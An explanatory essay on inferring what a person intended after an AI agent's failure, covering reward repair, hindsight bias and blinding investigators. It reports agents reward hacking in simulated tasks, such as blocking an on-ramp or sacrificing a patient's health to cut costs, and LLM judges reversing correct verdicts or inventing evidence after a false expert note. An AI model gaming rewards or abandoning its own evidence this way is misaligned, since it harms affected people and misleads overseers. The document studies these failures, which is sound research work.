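We can treat which accounts the manager had in mind as unknown by mixing the two imaginary samples. If there is a 10% chance that she was thinking of dormant paying accounts, her request is only about 1.2 times as probable under A as under B, compared with eight times if she certainly was. An investigator could easily assume that she was thinking about the whole database, because her request has the form of a general rule, and the missing exception for paying customers would then look deliberate.

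#### Literal and pedagogic authors

An author may also choose her words or actions to teach the reader something. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a *literal* person, who simply pursues a goal, with a *pedagogic* person, who acts in a way that reveals the goal to an observer. Readers can assume either kind of person. (A literal reader in this sense still draws inferences about the goal, but doesn't assume that the person is trying to teach.)

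Suppose a robot has to infer whether it may drive on grass, given that it may drive on pavement. It sees a person take the pavement. If grass were allowed, a literal person would be equally likely to take either route. A robot that reads the person as literal therefore concludes only that the pavement route is twice as probable if grass is forbidden as if it is allowed. A pedagogic person would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, to show that it was. A robot that reads the person as pedagogic therefore concludes that grass is forbidden, which is far too strong a conclusion if the person was just walking to the other side.

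Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations of person and reader always rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. Pedagogic person, pedagogic reader
2. Pedagogic person, literal reader
3. Literal person, literal reader
4. Literal person, pedagogic reader

By definition, each reader does as well as possible with the kind of person it assumes, so 1 ranks above 2 and 3 ranks above 4. A pedagogic person is also, by definition, at least as helpful to a literal reader as a literal person is, so 2 ranks above 3.

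Milli and Dragan conclude that a literal reader is safer when we don't know whether the person is literal or pedagogic. This holds if we want to avoid the worst case, which occurs when the reader assumes a literal person is pedagogic. But the opposite mistake, taking a pedagogic person literally, could lose more compared with making the correct assumption.

The evidence from real people is more persuasive. Milli and Dragan reanalysed an experiment in which 60 participants moved through grids with coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe or dangerous, and stepping on a dangerous colour lost the participant points. Some participants were just trying to score well. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that their bonus would depend on the learner's score. The reader had to work out which of the eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct.

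As expected, the pedagogic reader did worse with participants who weren't teaching. Surprisingly, even with those who were, it did slightly worse than the literal reader, though not significantly. One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of participants who were not asked to teach, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic reader's accuracy fell to 90%, too small a drop to explain its results with real people. Using a more realistic model of the participants didn't help either, which is another case where better prediction didn't improve the inference about the goal.

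These participants were demonstrating a goal with their moves, not writing instructions, so the results may not carry over exactly. Still, it seems sensible to start by assuming that the author wrote something that worked for the cases she had in mind, and to treat an omission as deliberate only if there is evidence that she wrote more carefully than that. If the manager had written "delete inactive accounts, except staff accounts", she would evidently have been thinking about exceptions, so her failure to mention paying customers would be stronger evidence that she left them out deliberately.

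Underestimating an author's care is also a mistake. If a lawyer spent a week wording a deletion policy, an investigator who treated every omission as an oversight would discard good evidence. The resulting conclusion is usually weaker than it needs to be, and the investigator can correct it after finding more evidence.

### Repairing the specification after a failure

After a failure, people often patch a specification instead of writing a new one. The patch reflects a guess about what the author wanted. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the original reward function and learns a correction, *g*, from people's comparisons of different runs:

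repaired reward = original reward + g

The correction applies to individual *transitions*, meaning a situation, an action and the situation that follows. The hope is that the original reward is wrong about only a few of them. The method also needs a *reference policy*, another way of doing the task. It doesn't have to be good, and might come from imitating a few human examples.

1. Train an agent on the current reward function, starting with the original.
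2. Collect runs from this agent and from the reference policy.
3. Pair each of the agent's runs with each of the reference runs, and ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit *g* to all the answers collected so far, and add it to the original reward.
5. Repeat with the repaired reward.

Many corrections could fit the same answers, so step 4 favours small ones by minimising

preference error + λ₁ × (correction where the original was right) + λ₂ × (correction to the better run where the original was wrong)

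The preference error is high when the repaired reward ranks runs differently from the person. The other two terms average the squared total correction over the relevant runs. The λ₁ term discourages changes to pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. When the original ranked a pair wrongly, the λ₂ term discourages raising the score of the better run, so the method mostly lowers the score of the worse one. This suits a reward function that scores some bad behaviour too highly. Both weights shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so enough evidence can outweigh these penalties.

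#### Results on four tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks in which maximising the original reward leads to bad behaviour.

| Task | Problem with the original reward | What the agent did | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Left out the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict lockdowns when infections were low | 6,241 |
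| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Put the cost of treatment first | Sacrificed the patient's health to save money | 1,521 |
| Controlling self-driving cars on a highway | Rewarded average speed, not short commutes | Blocked the on-ramp so that other cars couldn't merge | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Counted tomatoes as watered if the agent stood at a sprinkler | Never watered all of them | 361 |

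After two rounds of repair, the method beat every alternative on three tasks. On the highway task, it matched a method that learned a reward function from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat all the alternatives on every task, and its agents outperformed the reference policies. When the researchers increased the repetitions from three to nine, the method's lead over each alternative was statistically significant in at least one round on every task except the highway one.

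The method worked even with a randomly initialised reference policy. But when the researchers replaced the original reward with a random one in the tomato task, the repair failed. The original specification has to contain some information about what its author wanted, and the manager's request certainly does.

In these experiments, a program that knew the true reward supplied the answers, with some random noise, because collecting so many from experts would have cost too much. The manager could hardly compare 361 pairs of deletion runs either. The program's true reward never changed, but her answers might reflect what she has wanted since the complaints. A repair based on them could therefore be right for the next run without revealing what she originally wanted.

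#### Recovering the goal or removing the symptom

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use two problems to show when a minimal repair is enough. In both, the agent chooses one of four states. The original reward wrongly ranks state 1 highest, and the reference policy goes to state 3. The person prefers state 3 to state 1, so the method lowers the reward for state 1. The agent then chooses state 4, which now has the highest reward.

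In one problem, state 4 is the best choice, so a single comparison repairs the agent's behaviour. In the other, a different state is even better. But the repaired reward already ranks state 4 above state 3, as the person does, so the method makes no further corrections and the agent never tries the best state.

The method's theoretical guarantee has the same limitation. If the answers are all correct and cover every pair of runs, the agent's behaviour, once it stops changing, is at least as good as the reference policy's. That could still be far from what the author wanted. Another version of the method sometimes compares runs from other policies to gather more information. It has a stronger guarantee for simple problems, but the researchers didn't use it on the four tasks.

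A minimal repair is therefore most likely to recover the intended goal when the original reward was right almost everywhere, was too high where it was wrong, and the comparisons included the situations where those errors mattered. If the comparisons cover only the failure somebody noticed, the repair may fix that failure and leave others.

In the deletion case, the obvious patch is to penalise the agent for deleting paying accounts and change the test to allow those accounts. If the manager wanted B, the patch recovers her goal. If she wanted C, the patch saves the 80 paying accounts, but the agent will keep deleting free accounts that their holders never closed. The patch also falls short if she wanted every holder to get a warning email first, because the holders of the other 920 accounts still wouldn't get one. If she wanted A, the patch doesn't recover her original goal, because it forbids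 deletions she intended when she wrote the request.

The complaints about lost subscriptions would stop in every case, so their absence wouldn't show which goal was right. The patched request has the same weakness as the original, because the manager would have written it with the 80 accounts in mind. It might still fail to protect an account with unspent credit, for example.

More training can also expose an incomplete repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Results stayed the same or improved in the highway and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, the agents did well at first but got worse when training continued for much longer. Checking the repair only at the original training length would not have revealed this problem.

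## Hindsight bias and how to limit it

Anyone investigating the deletion case already knows that customers complained and the manager objected. This can make it seem obvious that she meant to keep the paying accounts (goal B) when she wrote the request, even though her request and test fit B no better than goal A, deleting every dormant account.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable, or an earlier aim clearer, because one knows what happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known historical conflict and told some of them how it ended. Those he told rated that ending as more probable than the other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

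Trying harder doesn't seem to eliminate hindsight bias. Christian and Mazor (2026) summarise later research, including a 2021 replication of Fischhoff's work, in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They report that people of all ages have trouble simulating ignorance, even when experimenters tell them to overcome this difficulty or reward them for pretending not to know.

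*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) describes *outcome bias*, a different mistake, as judging a decision by its result rather than by the information available at the time. In the deletion case, "she must have wanted to keep the paying customers" would be hindsight bias, and "the agent reasoned badly, because look what happened" would be outcome bias. Each can lead to the other, since calling the agent's reasoning bad already assumes a goal such as B.

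### How a new wish gets an old date

Suppose the manager wrote her request on Monday, read the complaints on Thursday, and only then formed a firm wish never to delete a paying account. When the investigator asks what she wanted on Monday, she remembers already having that wish. She may be answering honestly, because she can't tell from memory that the wish dates from Thursday. The investigator can make the same mistake without asking her, by assuming she already had these concerns when she wrote the request.

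A reconstructed goal may reflect hindsight bias if it covers exactly what went wrong and nothing else. A manager who already cared about customers' money on Monday would probably have wanted to protect accounts with unspent credit as well. If the investigator's statement of her goal makes an exception only for paid subscriptions, the investigator may have taken that exception from the complaints. This is weak evidence, because people often describe a broad wish by its most recent example.

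The bias can raise B's starting probability or distort the estimate of how likely some evidence would be under A. It can also shape the list of candidates, since an investigator who had never heard of the complaints might have listed a goal about warning emails and missed the one about subscriptions. This last effect isn't always harmful. The complaints revealed that dormant paying accounts existed, which was already true on Monday, so B may belong on the list even if the investigator only thought of it because of the complaints.

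Knowing the outcome can also bias an observer in the opposite direction. An observer who assumes that the agent was competent may infer the goal from the end state and conclude that she wanted all 1,000 accounts gone.

### What the complaints and the objection are worth

Events after the run can still be evidence, but only to the extent that they are more probable under one candidate goal than under another.

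The complaints fail this test. Customers who lose a paid account will complain whatever the manager intended. Given that the agent deleted the accounts, complaints are equally likely under A and B, so even eighty of them don't favor either one.

The manager's objection is some evidence that she did not want A. If she wanted B, or wanted to delete only accounts that their holders had closed (goal C), she would very probably object, say with probability 0.9. But she might well object even if she had wanted A, say with probability 0.6, because she has lost income, has angry customers to deal with, and may have to explain herself to her boss. The table starts from the probabilities after taking the request and the test into account, and adds a second investigator who thinks that a manager who got what she wanted would hardly ever object.

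| Goal | Before the objection | Chance she objects | Result | Chance in the second investigator's view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.04 |

Both investigators use the same rule and the same objection, but the first puts the probability of B at 0.58 and the second at 0.86. If 0.6 is about right, the difference is the second investigator's hindsight bias. It arises entirely because the second investigator used 0.1, assuming that people don't regret getting what they asked for.

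The 0.6 is a guess, and 0.3 would also be reasonable, which would put B at 0.72. The investigator could get a better estimate from other cases where somebody carried out a manager's request exactly as she meant it and customers then complained. The estimate would come from how often the manager disowned the request.

The objection would be much stronger evidence if it had come earlier. Suppose the manager had seen the list of deleted accounts before any customer wrote in, and had objected at once. She would have had little reason to do that if she wanted A, so we might put the chance of this objection at 0.05 under A and 0.8 under either B or C. The probability of B would then rise to 0.90. The investigator should therefore find out exactly when she objected and what she had read by then.

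### Do language models have the bias?

A firm might hand the whole investigation to a language model, but models learn from text written by people who have hindsight bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 30,000 tests in total. In each test, a model answered two nearly identical questions about a management decision, one of which contained a detail designed to trigger a particular bias. The paper reports evidence of every bias in at least some of the models, which are now old.

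Newer language models did surprisingly well in a direct test of hindsight bias. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one session, a model estimated how likely an outcome was. In a separate session, it learned that the outcome had happened, and had to set this aside and reconstruct the prediction from the situation alone. Hindsight bias would make the second estimate higher. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the second estimate was slightly lower on average, as if the models had overcorrected.

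The instruction to set the outcome aside seems to have mattered for some models. Without it, Sonnet's estimates were 3.93 percentage points higher, and Gemini's in its high-effort setting were 0.85 points higher. Jhang notes that the situations come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training. Predicting everyday events is also much simpler than reconstructing someone's aim.

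Other results are less reassuring. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 paper in which knowing the outcome affected models' judgements of legal responsibility much more than it affected people's. In a 2026 study of clinical reasoning, Matsuura and colleagues gave models complete patient timelines, including data from after the moment in question. According to Nakayashiki, the models' judgements shifted in a way that suggests hindsight. A trace with the complaints attached gives an investigator the same kind of later information.

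Hindsight can also make the right clue look easier to find than it was. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), ten general-purpose models diagnosed patients from a limited amount of evidence. They reached the right diagnosis 33.1% of the time when they had to choose evidence step by step, without knowing what each test would show, and 73.5% of the time when they could see the whole case except the diagnosis and pick out the same amount of evidence. Similarly, an investigator who has read the complaints goes straight to the subscription column, which was one column among many when the agent read it.

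#### Hindsight in the record

Removing the complaints from the file may not be enough, because people write much of the file after the event. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compares the case descriptions that medical benchmarks use with the structured record made when the patient arrived. The later descriptions made diagnosis much easier for language models. The analysis was exploratory, and hindsight may not account for the whole difference, because the arrival record lacks the doctor's notes from that time.

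The counterpart in the deletion case is the incident ticket. If its title is "Agent deleted paying customers", it describes the 80 accounts by the one property that separates B from A. In the database on the day of the run, those accounts were only rows with a value in a subscription column. An investigator should read the original request, the test, the sample and the raw trace before the ticket.

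### Lessons drawn from bad luck

Nakayashiki's October 2026 experiment tested what happens when a model writes up a failure that was nobody's fault. Many agents now keep written lessons from earlier runs and read them before each new run. If a sound decision fails by chance, the agent may record a lesson not to make it again.

The experiment used 256 invented settings, each with a recurring office task, such as exporting data, and two tools for it. A log of past runs showed that one tool was clearly more reliable. In a scripted previous run, an agent chose that tool, which failed because of a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. Then a new session of the same model read the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool.

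Across 11 models, the reader chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when given a lesson written after a failure, compared with 0.4% when given either an irrelevant note or a lesson written after a success. The reader already had the log, so the lesson added no new observations, and one more failure could not have changed which tool was better.

Part of this effect is defensible, because in half the settings a reader could reasonably suspect that the tool had developed a fault. The effect was about 18 percentage points in those settings, but only about 4 points in the other half, where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The models also differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading the failure lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

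When the scripted agent chose the worse tool and it happened to work, the lesson hardly ever led the reader to choose that tool. The wording of the instructions may explain this, though Nakayashiki did not test it. After a failure, the writer is told to reflect on why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that something in the run was at fault.

This is evidence about outcome bias and future choices, and the models weren't inferring anyone's goal. But an incident template that opens with "What went wrong?" also assumes that something went wrong, whereas under A nothing went wrong during the run.

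### One false note

The outcomes given in the experiments so far were true, but Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave their models a false verdict. The models judged other agents' work, and each could read the full trace and use tools to inspect the files or database the agent had left behind. After a judge gave its own verdict on a run, the researchers asked it to judge the run again with one extra sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

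Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but failed the run because the expert had failed it.

In 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges investigated properly, reached the right conclusion in their own words and then deferred to the note. The smaller open-weight judges more often stopped searching early or invented evidence. The Claude judges were also more likely to defer to it in the runs where they investigated longest. This is only a correlation, and harder cases may have caused both, but it suggests that telling a model to investigate longer won't fix the problem.

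A note that asserted a fault swayed the judge far more than one that asked it to check for the fault. Confident wording swayed it more than tentative wording, though even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one correct verdict in ten. On four of the five sets of tasks, judges were easier to persuade to condemn good work than to approve bad work. So "check which accounts the agent deleted, and whether the request covered them" is a better brief for an investigator than "find out why the agent wrongly deleted our customers".

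Brown and colleagues measured deference to a stated verdict, which isn't quite hindsight bias. The judges in their study accepted a false claim about the run, while an investigator who has read the complaints has a true belief about the outcome. In practice, whoever tells an investigator the outcome usually passes on a verdict as well.

### Hindsight relabelling in training

One branch of machine learning deliberately replaces the goal with the outcome. Suppose an agent is told to go to a blue flag and ends up at a red one. The run is a failed attempt to reach the blue flag, but it is still a good demonstration of how to reach the red one. *Hindsight experience replay*, introduced for robots in 2017, relabels such runs with the outcome as the goal so that the agent can learn from them.

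Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spinning Straw into Gold*, do this with language-model agents:

1. The agent attempts the task it was given, and the method keeps the whole trace.
2. A second language model reads the trace and lists every goal that the agent achieved, including any it achieved along the way.
3. For each of those goals, the second model marks which actions helped.
4. The agent then trains on each new goal paired with its trace. The training skips the irrelevant actions and favours demonstrations that are longer and more direct.

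In one example, the instruction was to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. The agent put a mug in the fridge, so the second model relabelled the run as putting a mug in a fridge. Adding this relabelling step raised the agents' success rate by 8% to 32% on a set of simulated household tasks. With less than a quarter of the expert demonstrations, the agents beat others that had trained on all of them.

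Relabelling is sound here because a training example only records that these actions, in this situation, put a mug in a fridge. That is true even if nobody wanted the mug there. The actions may be a clumsy way to reach the new goal, which is why the method skips the irrelevant ones.

The same step would be absurd as an account of intent, because the goal would always match the outcome and no run could ever fail. The deletion run removed every account that had been dormant for 365 days, made the database smaller and ended 80 paid subscriptions. A relabeller could correctly list all of these, though the manager did not set out to end subscriptions under any of the candidate goals. The list is the same under A, B and C, so it can't help to choose between them.

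If the manager's firm relabels its agents' runs for training and keeps only the new labels, an investigator may later open a trace whose stated goal only describes what happened. The firm should store the original instruction with every trace and mark relabelled goals as such.

### Hiding the outcome

The most direct way to limit hindsight bias is to keep the outcome from whoever does the reconstruction. Someone using a language model may be inclined to give it the whole file and tell it to ignore the complaints. Christian and Mazor tested how well this kind of instruction works, with race and gender, rather than outcomes, as the information to ignore.

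They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also asked each model about versions that mentioned neither, to see what it would decide without that information. The table gives the average distance, in log-odds, between a model's answer and the answer it gave without that information. A distance of 1.34 means the odds of "yes" changed by a factor of almost four.

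| What the model had | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy as well, with the full version still in view | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave when blind. The instruction to imagine not knowing, which we would naturally give an investigator, moved them furthest. The instructions somewhat reduced the models' average preference for particular groups, but individual answers shifted more than before.

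Withholding the information worked. Christian and Mazor let the models consult a fresh copy of themselves that had seen only the redacted version. The models mostly adopted the copy's answer, so their answers were closer to the blind answers than with no intervention.

A second test used 60 disputes in which the user was a party. Telling GPT-4.1 not to favour the user made it overcorrect and side against the user. Showing the models a blind copy's judgement helped here too, though less completely. The models accepted that judgement more readily when it favoured the user. A model investigating for the manager might likewise accept a blind reconstruction more readily when it clears her of blame.

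These two models are well behind current ones, and Jhang's newer models came close to their own earlier predictions when told to set the outcome aside. But the results differ less than they seem to, because Jhang reports an average in which upward and downward errors cancel out. Christian and Mazor found that average bias can shrink while individual answers get worse. The individual error is what matters to an investigator, who has only one case.

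Redaction can miss indirect clues. When the models wrote their own redacted questions, they usually removed explicit mentions of gender but often left "he" or "she" in place. GPT-4.1 did this in 18% to 33% of its requests, and Qwen in well over half. The deletion file contains similar clues to the outcome, such as a folder called "subscription incident" or a query somebody ran on Friday to count the paying accounts. A person who already knows the outcome should prepare the file, and somebody else should check it.

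#### When the model already knows

Hiding the outcome doesn't prevent hindsight bias if the model learned it in training. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of economic data from past years and asked them to propose hypotheses about where markets were heading. When Jia added only the date to an otherwise anonymous snapshot, all six of the 2026 models tested became more pessimistic about crisis months relative to calm ones. When the date was false, their pessimism tended to match the date rather than the data. Jia also cites work by others in which models told to disregard everything after a cutoff still fell 52% short of behaving like models that didn't know what happened later.

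The manager's 80 accounts never made the news, so this shouldn't affect her investigator, but it could easily affect an investigation of Summer Yue's inbox or the attack on Hugging Face. For cases like those, the person preparing the file would have to remove names and dates too, or use a model whose training ended before the incident.

### Cutting the trace

A trace usually shows how the run ended, so the investigator can work from a copy with the ending removed. The natural place to cut is just before the critical failure step, but to choose that step the investigator must already have a view about the goal.

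It is safer to cut the trace before the first action on which the candidate goals disagree, which here is the first deletion. The cut is still a clue, because a reader will suspect that something happened next. The classifiers that Xu and Gao studied used a similar clue in runs where the written reasoning stopped at the inserted error. Cutting several copies at different points, or mixing in traces of runs that went well, would make the end of the copy less informative.

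The investigator can cut much more of the trace when reconstructing the manager's goal than when reconstructing the agent's. Her request, the test and the sample rows were all complete before the agent did anything, so someone could reconstruct her goal from these alone, without seeing the trace. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Withholding information is beneficial in general, but neither Christian and Mazor nor Brown and colleagues shortened traces in this way.

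### Writing the reconstruction first

In a small firm, the investigator may already have heard about the complaints. If the investigator hasn't read them in detail, it is still worth writing down the reconstruction before reading them, with a probability for each candidate goal and the reasons for it. The investigator can still change their mind later, but the written version will show that they did. Brown and colleagues could tell that the false note had altered a verdict only because they already had the judge's verdict without it.

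Before looking at each later piece of evidence, the investigator should also write down how likely it would be. Monday's information is enough to answer the question "If she wanted A and customers complained, how likely is it that she would object?" Most people would probably give a lower number after reading a furious message from her. A colleague who hasn't heard whether she objected could supply the estimate instead.

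### Alternatives and independent investigators

Another precaution is to make the investigator argue for an explanation other than the obvious one. Nakayashiki's remedies are a rough test of this. In one version of the experiment, the instructions told the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, and that a single outcome doesn't prove a decision right or wrong. Readers then chose the worse tool in 7.5% of cases, down from 11.6%. In another version, the model got the same neutral instructions whether the decision had succeeded or failed, and could say that nothing needed to change, which lowered the figure to 3.1%.

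The second version changed two things at once, and neither version worked for every model. Mistral Large 4 stayed between 15% and 18% throughout. Still, an explicit option to find no fault takes little effort to add. For the deletion case, the form should include the answer "the run did what she wanted, and she has since changed her mind".

Merely asking for more answers may backfire, and it doesn't ensure that an investigator considers an alternative, because the answers may all be versions of B. Jhang also had models give five weighted estimates in one response instead of a single estimate, and measured how far a model's reconstructed estimate lay above or below the prediction it made without knowing the outcome. For Gemini in its high-effort setting, asking for five estimates instead of one moved that difference about 4.5 percentage points upward, the direction of hindsight bias.

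Several people or models working separately can catch mistakes that one would miss. But averaging their answers removes only the errors that differ between them. If all have read the complaints, they may agree on B because they share a bias. Repeated questions also don't guarantee independent answers, as Jhang's five estimates came from a single response and each could influence the next. Using models from different developers is probably better, given how differently Nakayashiki's 11 models reacted to the same kind of failure.

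With enough investigators, a firm could repeat Fischhoff's design on its own case. Half would get the file with the outcome and half without it. Suppose the blind group puts B at 0.49 on average and the informed group puts it at 0.86. The objection justifies a rise to about 0.58, and the rest of the difference needs another explanation.

### What blinding costs

Blinding removes good evidence as well as bad. In the manager's case the loss is small, because her late objection raises the probability of B only from 0.49 to 0.58. If she had objected before any customer complained, an investigator who stayed blinded throughout would have missed the best evidence in the file. Blinded investigators may also never think of the right goal.

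Brown and colleagues measured this drawback for their judges. The added note always contradicted the judge's verdict, so when the judge had been wrong, the note was right and could correct it. They tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often the note still reversed a correct verdict and how often it still corrected a wrong one.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected |
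|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| An instruction not to defer to any earlier verdict | 5% | 12% |
| Written advice distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second check on every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The instruction not to defer kept the most correct verdicts from being overturned, but it also blocked the most corrections. It saved 13 of every 100 correct verdicts and blocked corrections to 18 of every 100 wrong ones. When a note contradicts the judge, the instruction therefore improves accuracy only if the judge alone would have been right more than about 58% of the time.

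Some of the lost corrections were not worth having. Only about a third came from the judge investigating better, and in most of the others it had deferred to a note that happened to be right. Two of the remedies had an unfair advantage, because the researchers wrote them knowing what kind of note the judge would face.

An investigator can avoid most of this drawback by postponing the outcome evidence instead of excluding it. The investigator bases the first reconstruction only on what existed before the run, leaving any planning note sealed. They then open the later evidence one piece at a time, in chronological order, and update the probabilities using the estimates already recorded. They can add new candidate goals at any stage, noting when each was added and what suggested it.

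This makes a large jump easy to question. To raise the probability of B from 0.49 to 0.86, an investigator needs evidence about nine times as probable under B as under A. The manager's objection has a probability of 0.9 under B and 0.6 under A, so it is only one and a half times as probable under B.

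## Checking the reconstructed goal against a recorded one

The investigator now has a written reconstruction, with a probability for each candidate goal, and a planning note that is still sealed. Before comparing them, the investigator has to judge whether the note is a good record of what the manager wanted, and decide what counts as agreement between two statements of a goal. What counts as agreement differs for goals in plain words, formal specifications and reward functions.

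### What counts as a recorded goal

A recorded goal could be in a planning note, a ticket, an earlier message to a colleague or a list of acceptance criteria (conditions the finished work has to meet), as long as it dates from before the run. The manager's request and test also date from before the run, but the investigator has already used them to build the reconstruction.

The investigator should first check when the record was written. A ticket opened on Monday may contain a sentence that someone added on Thursday, after the complaints, so the investigator should find the edit history and read the last version from before the run. A record can also be too old. If the manager planned a clean-up in spring and ordered it in autumn, she may have changed her mind in between.

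The freshest records come from asking people while they work. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Act2Intention*, used phone logs from 90 people who typed a short statement of their intention when the software detected that they had switched apps. That left little time for memories to shift, though some statements may have followed the actions they described. (Yan and colleagues also generated a large amount of synthetic data, which contains no real person's goal.)

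The investigator should next check whether the record is complete enough to be useful. A note that reads "clear out inactive accounts this week" would have the same gap as the request, and would fit both goal A (delete every dormant account) and goal B (keep the paying ones). A note that gives a reason is much more useful, because the reason may settle cases that its author never listed. The investigator should also check who wrote the note. If it came from the manager's boss, it records what the boss wanted, and the manager may have wanted something else.

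#### Why the record has to stay sealed

A reconstruction based on the note that records the goal would agree with that note even if the method were worthless. Coding benchmarks avoid the same problem by using hidden tests. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) explains that the model writes its program from a description, without access to the tests that will score it.

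An investigator can use a record to test a reconstruction only once. If the reconstruction disagrees with a note of the intended goal and the investigator revises the reconstruction to fit, the revised version may well be better, but its agreement with the note is no longer evidence that it is right. Testing the new version takes another record, and a ticket copied from the note wouldn't do, since it would repeat any mistakes in the note.

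### When two descriptions state the same goal

Two people rarely describe a goal in the same words, so an investigator needs a rule for when two descriptions count as the same goal. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2025) provides one, as part of a study of how well people and language models can infer a user's goal from the recorded screens and actions of a web or phone session.

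In their definition, one task *satisfies* another if every reasonable way of fulfilling the first also fulfils the second. "Purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh". The reverse doesn't hold, because a ticket for a later train would fulfil only the second task. Two descriptions *match* if each satisfies the other, and they match partially if only one does.

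Whether the reconstructed goal matches the recorded one depends on the website the user is on. "Find a large dining table" matches "find a dining table for 10-12 people" on a site that classifies tables of that size as large, but perhaps not on another site.

In the manager's sample, A and B require the same deletions, so by this definition they match. In the full database they don't match even partially, because A requires the agent to delete 80 accounts that B requires it to keep. Those accounts are *separating cases*, concrete situations in which two candidate goals require different behaviour. A comparison of two goals is informative only if it includes separating cases.

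#### How often people recover the original goal

Berkovitch and colleagues took their runs from existing datasets of people carrying out tasks that had already been written down, so each run had a recorded goal. Two people who didn't know the datasets wrote descriptions for 50 web runs and 50 Android runs. The table shows how often the descriptions matched in both directions. The model scores come from 100 descriptions per dataset that a person checked, and are now mainly of historical interest.

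| Comparison | Web | Android |
|---|---|---|
| People's descriptions with the original goal | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| The two people's descriptions with each other | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the original goal | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 with the original goal | 0.44 | 0.59 |

On Android, the two people agreed with each other much more often than with the original goal, in many cases because the run contained no sign of that goal. If the task was "Turn WiFi on" and the WiFi was already on, the recording only showed someone opening the settings, so people inferred a more general task such as "Show WiFi settings". Two careful investigators can therefore independently reach the same wrong answer, and their agreement wouldn't reveal the mistake.

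Berkovitch and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether descriptions matched. Its verdicts agreed only weakly with a person's (kappa 0.48), while people judging the same relation agreed with each other at 0.77 on web runs and 0.86 on Android runs. They call 0.48 moderate and think the automatic judge could be useful during development, but they still think manual evaluation is needed. A newer model might do better, but when there is only one note to compare, a person can read it instead.

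#### The assumption that the run succeeded

The study assumes that every run achieved what the user wanted, so it counts any description that the run doesn't fulfil as wrong. This is reasonable for successful runs but would often rule out the right answer for failed ones. If the manager had wanted B, the deletion run would not have fulfilled her goal, so this rule would reject B and accept A. An investigator can still use the satisfaction relation to compare one goal with another, but has to drop the requirement that the run fulfil the reconstructed goal.

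### Newer studies, and what they do with failed runs

*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025), which comes partly from the same research group, replaces the yes-or-no match with a count of facts. A language model splits both descriptions into separate facts, such as "book a flight", "the flight is to LAX" and "the flight is on Friday". *Precision* is the share of facts in the reconstruction that also appear in the recorded goal, and it is low when the reconstruction adds things. *Recall* is the share of facts in the recorded goal that the reconstruction includes, and it is low when the reconstruction misses some. With a small Gemini model, the paper's best method reached a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.75 on web runs.

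These scores help locate a difference, but they weight every fact equally. Suppose the recorded goal contains two facts, "delete accounts" and "the accounts are dormant", and the reconstruction adds a third, "keep the paying ones". Recall is perfect and precision is two thirds, which gives a combined score (F1) of 0.80. That is higher than the 0.75 average for Cohen and colleagues' method, even though the extra fact determines what happens to 80 customers.

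The 80% and 76% from the earlier study measure agreement with the original goal, but Cohen and colleagues cite them as agreement between people and suggest treating them as a practical ceiling. The two measures differ little for web runs but a lot for Android, where people agreed with each other 94% of the time.

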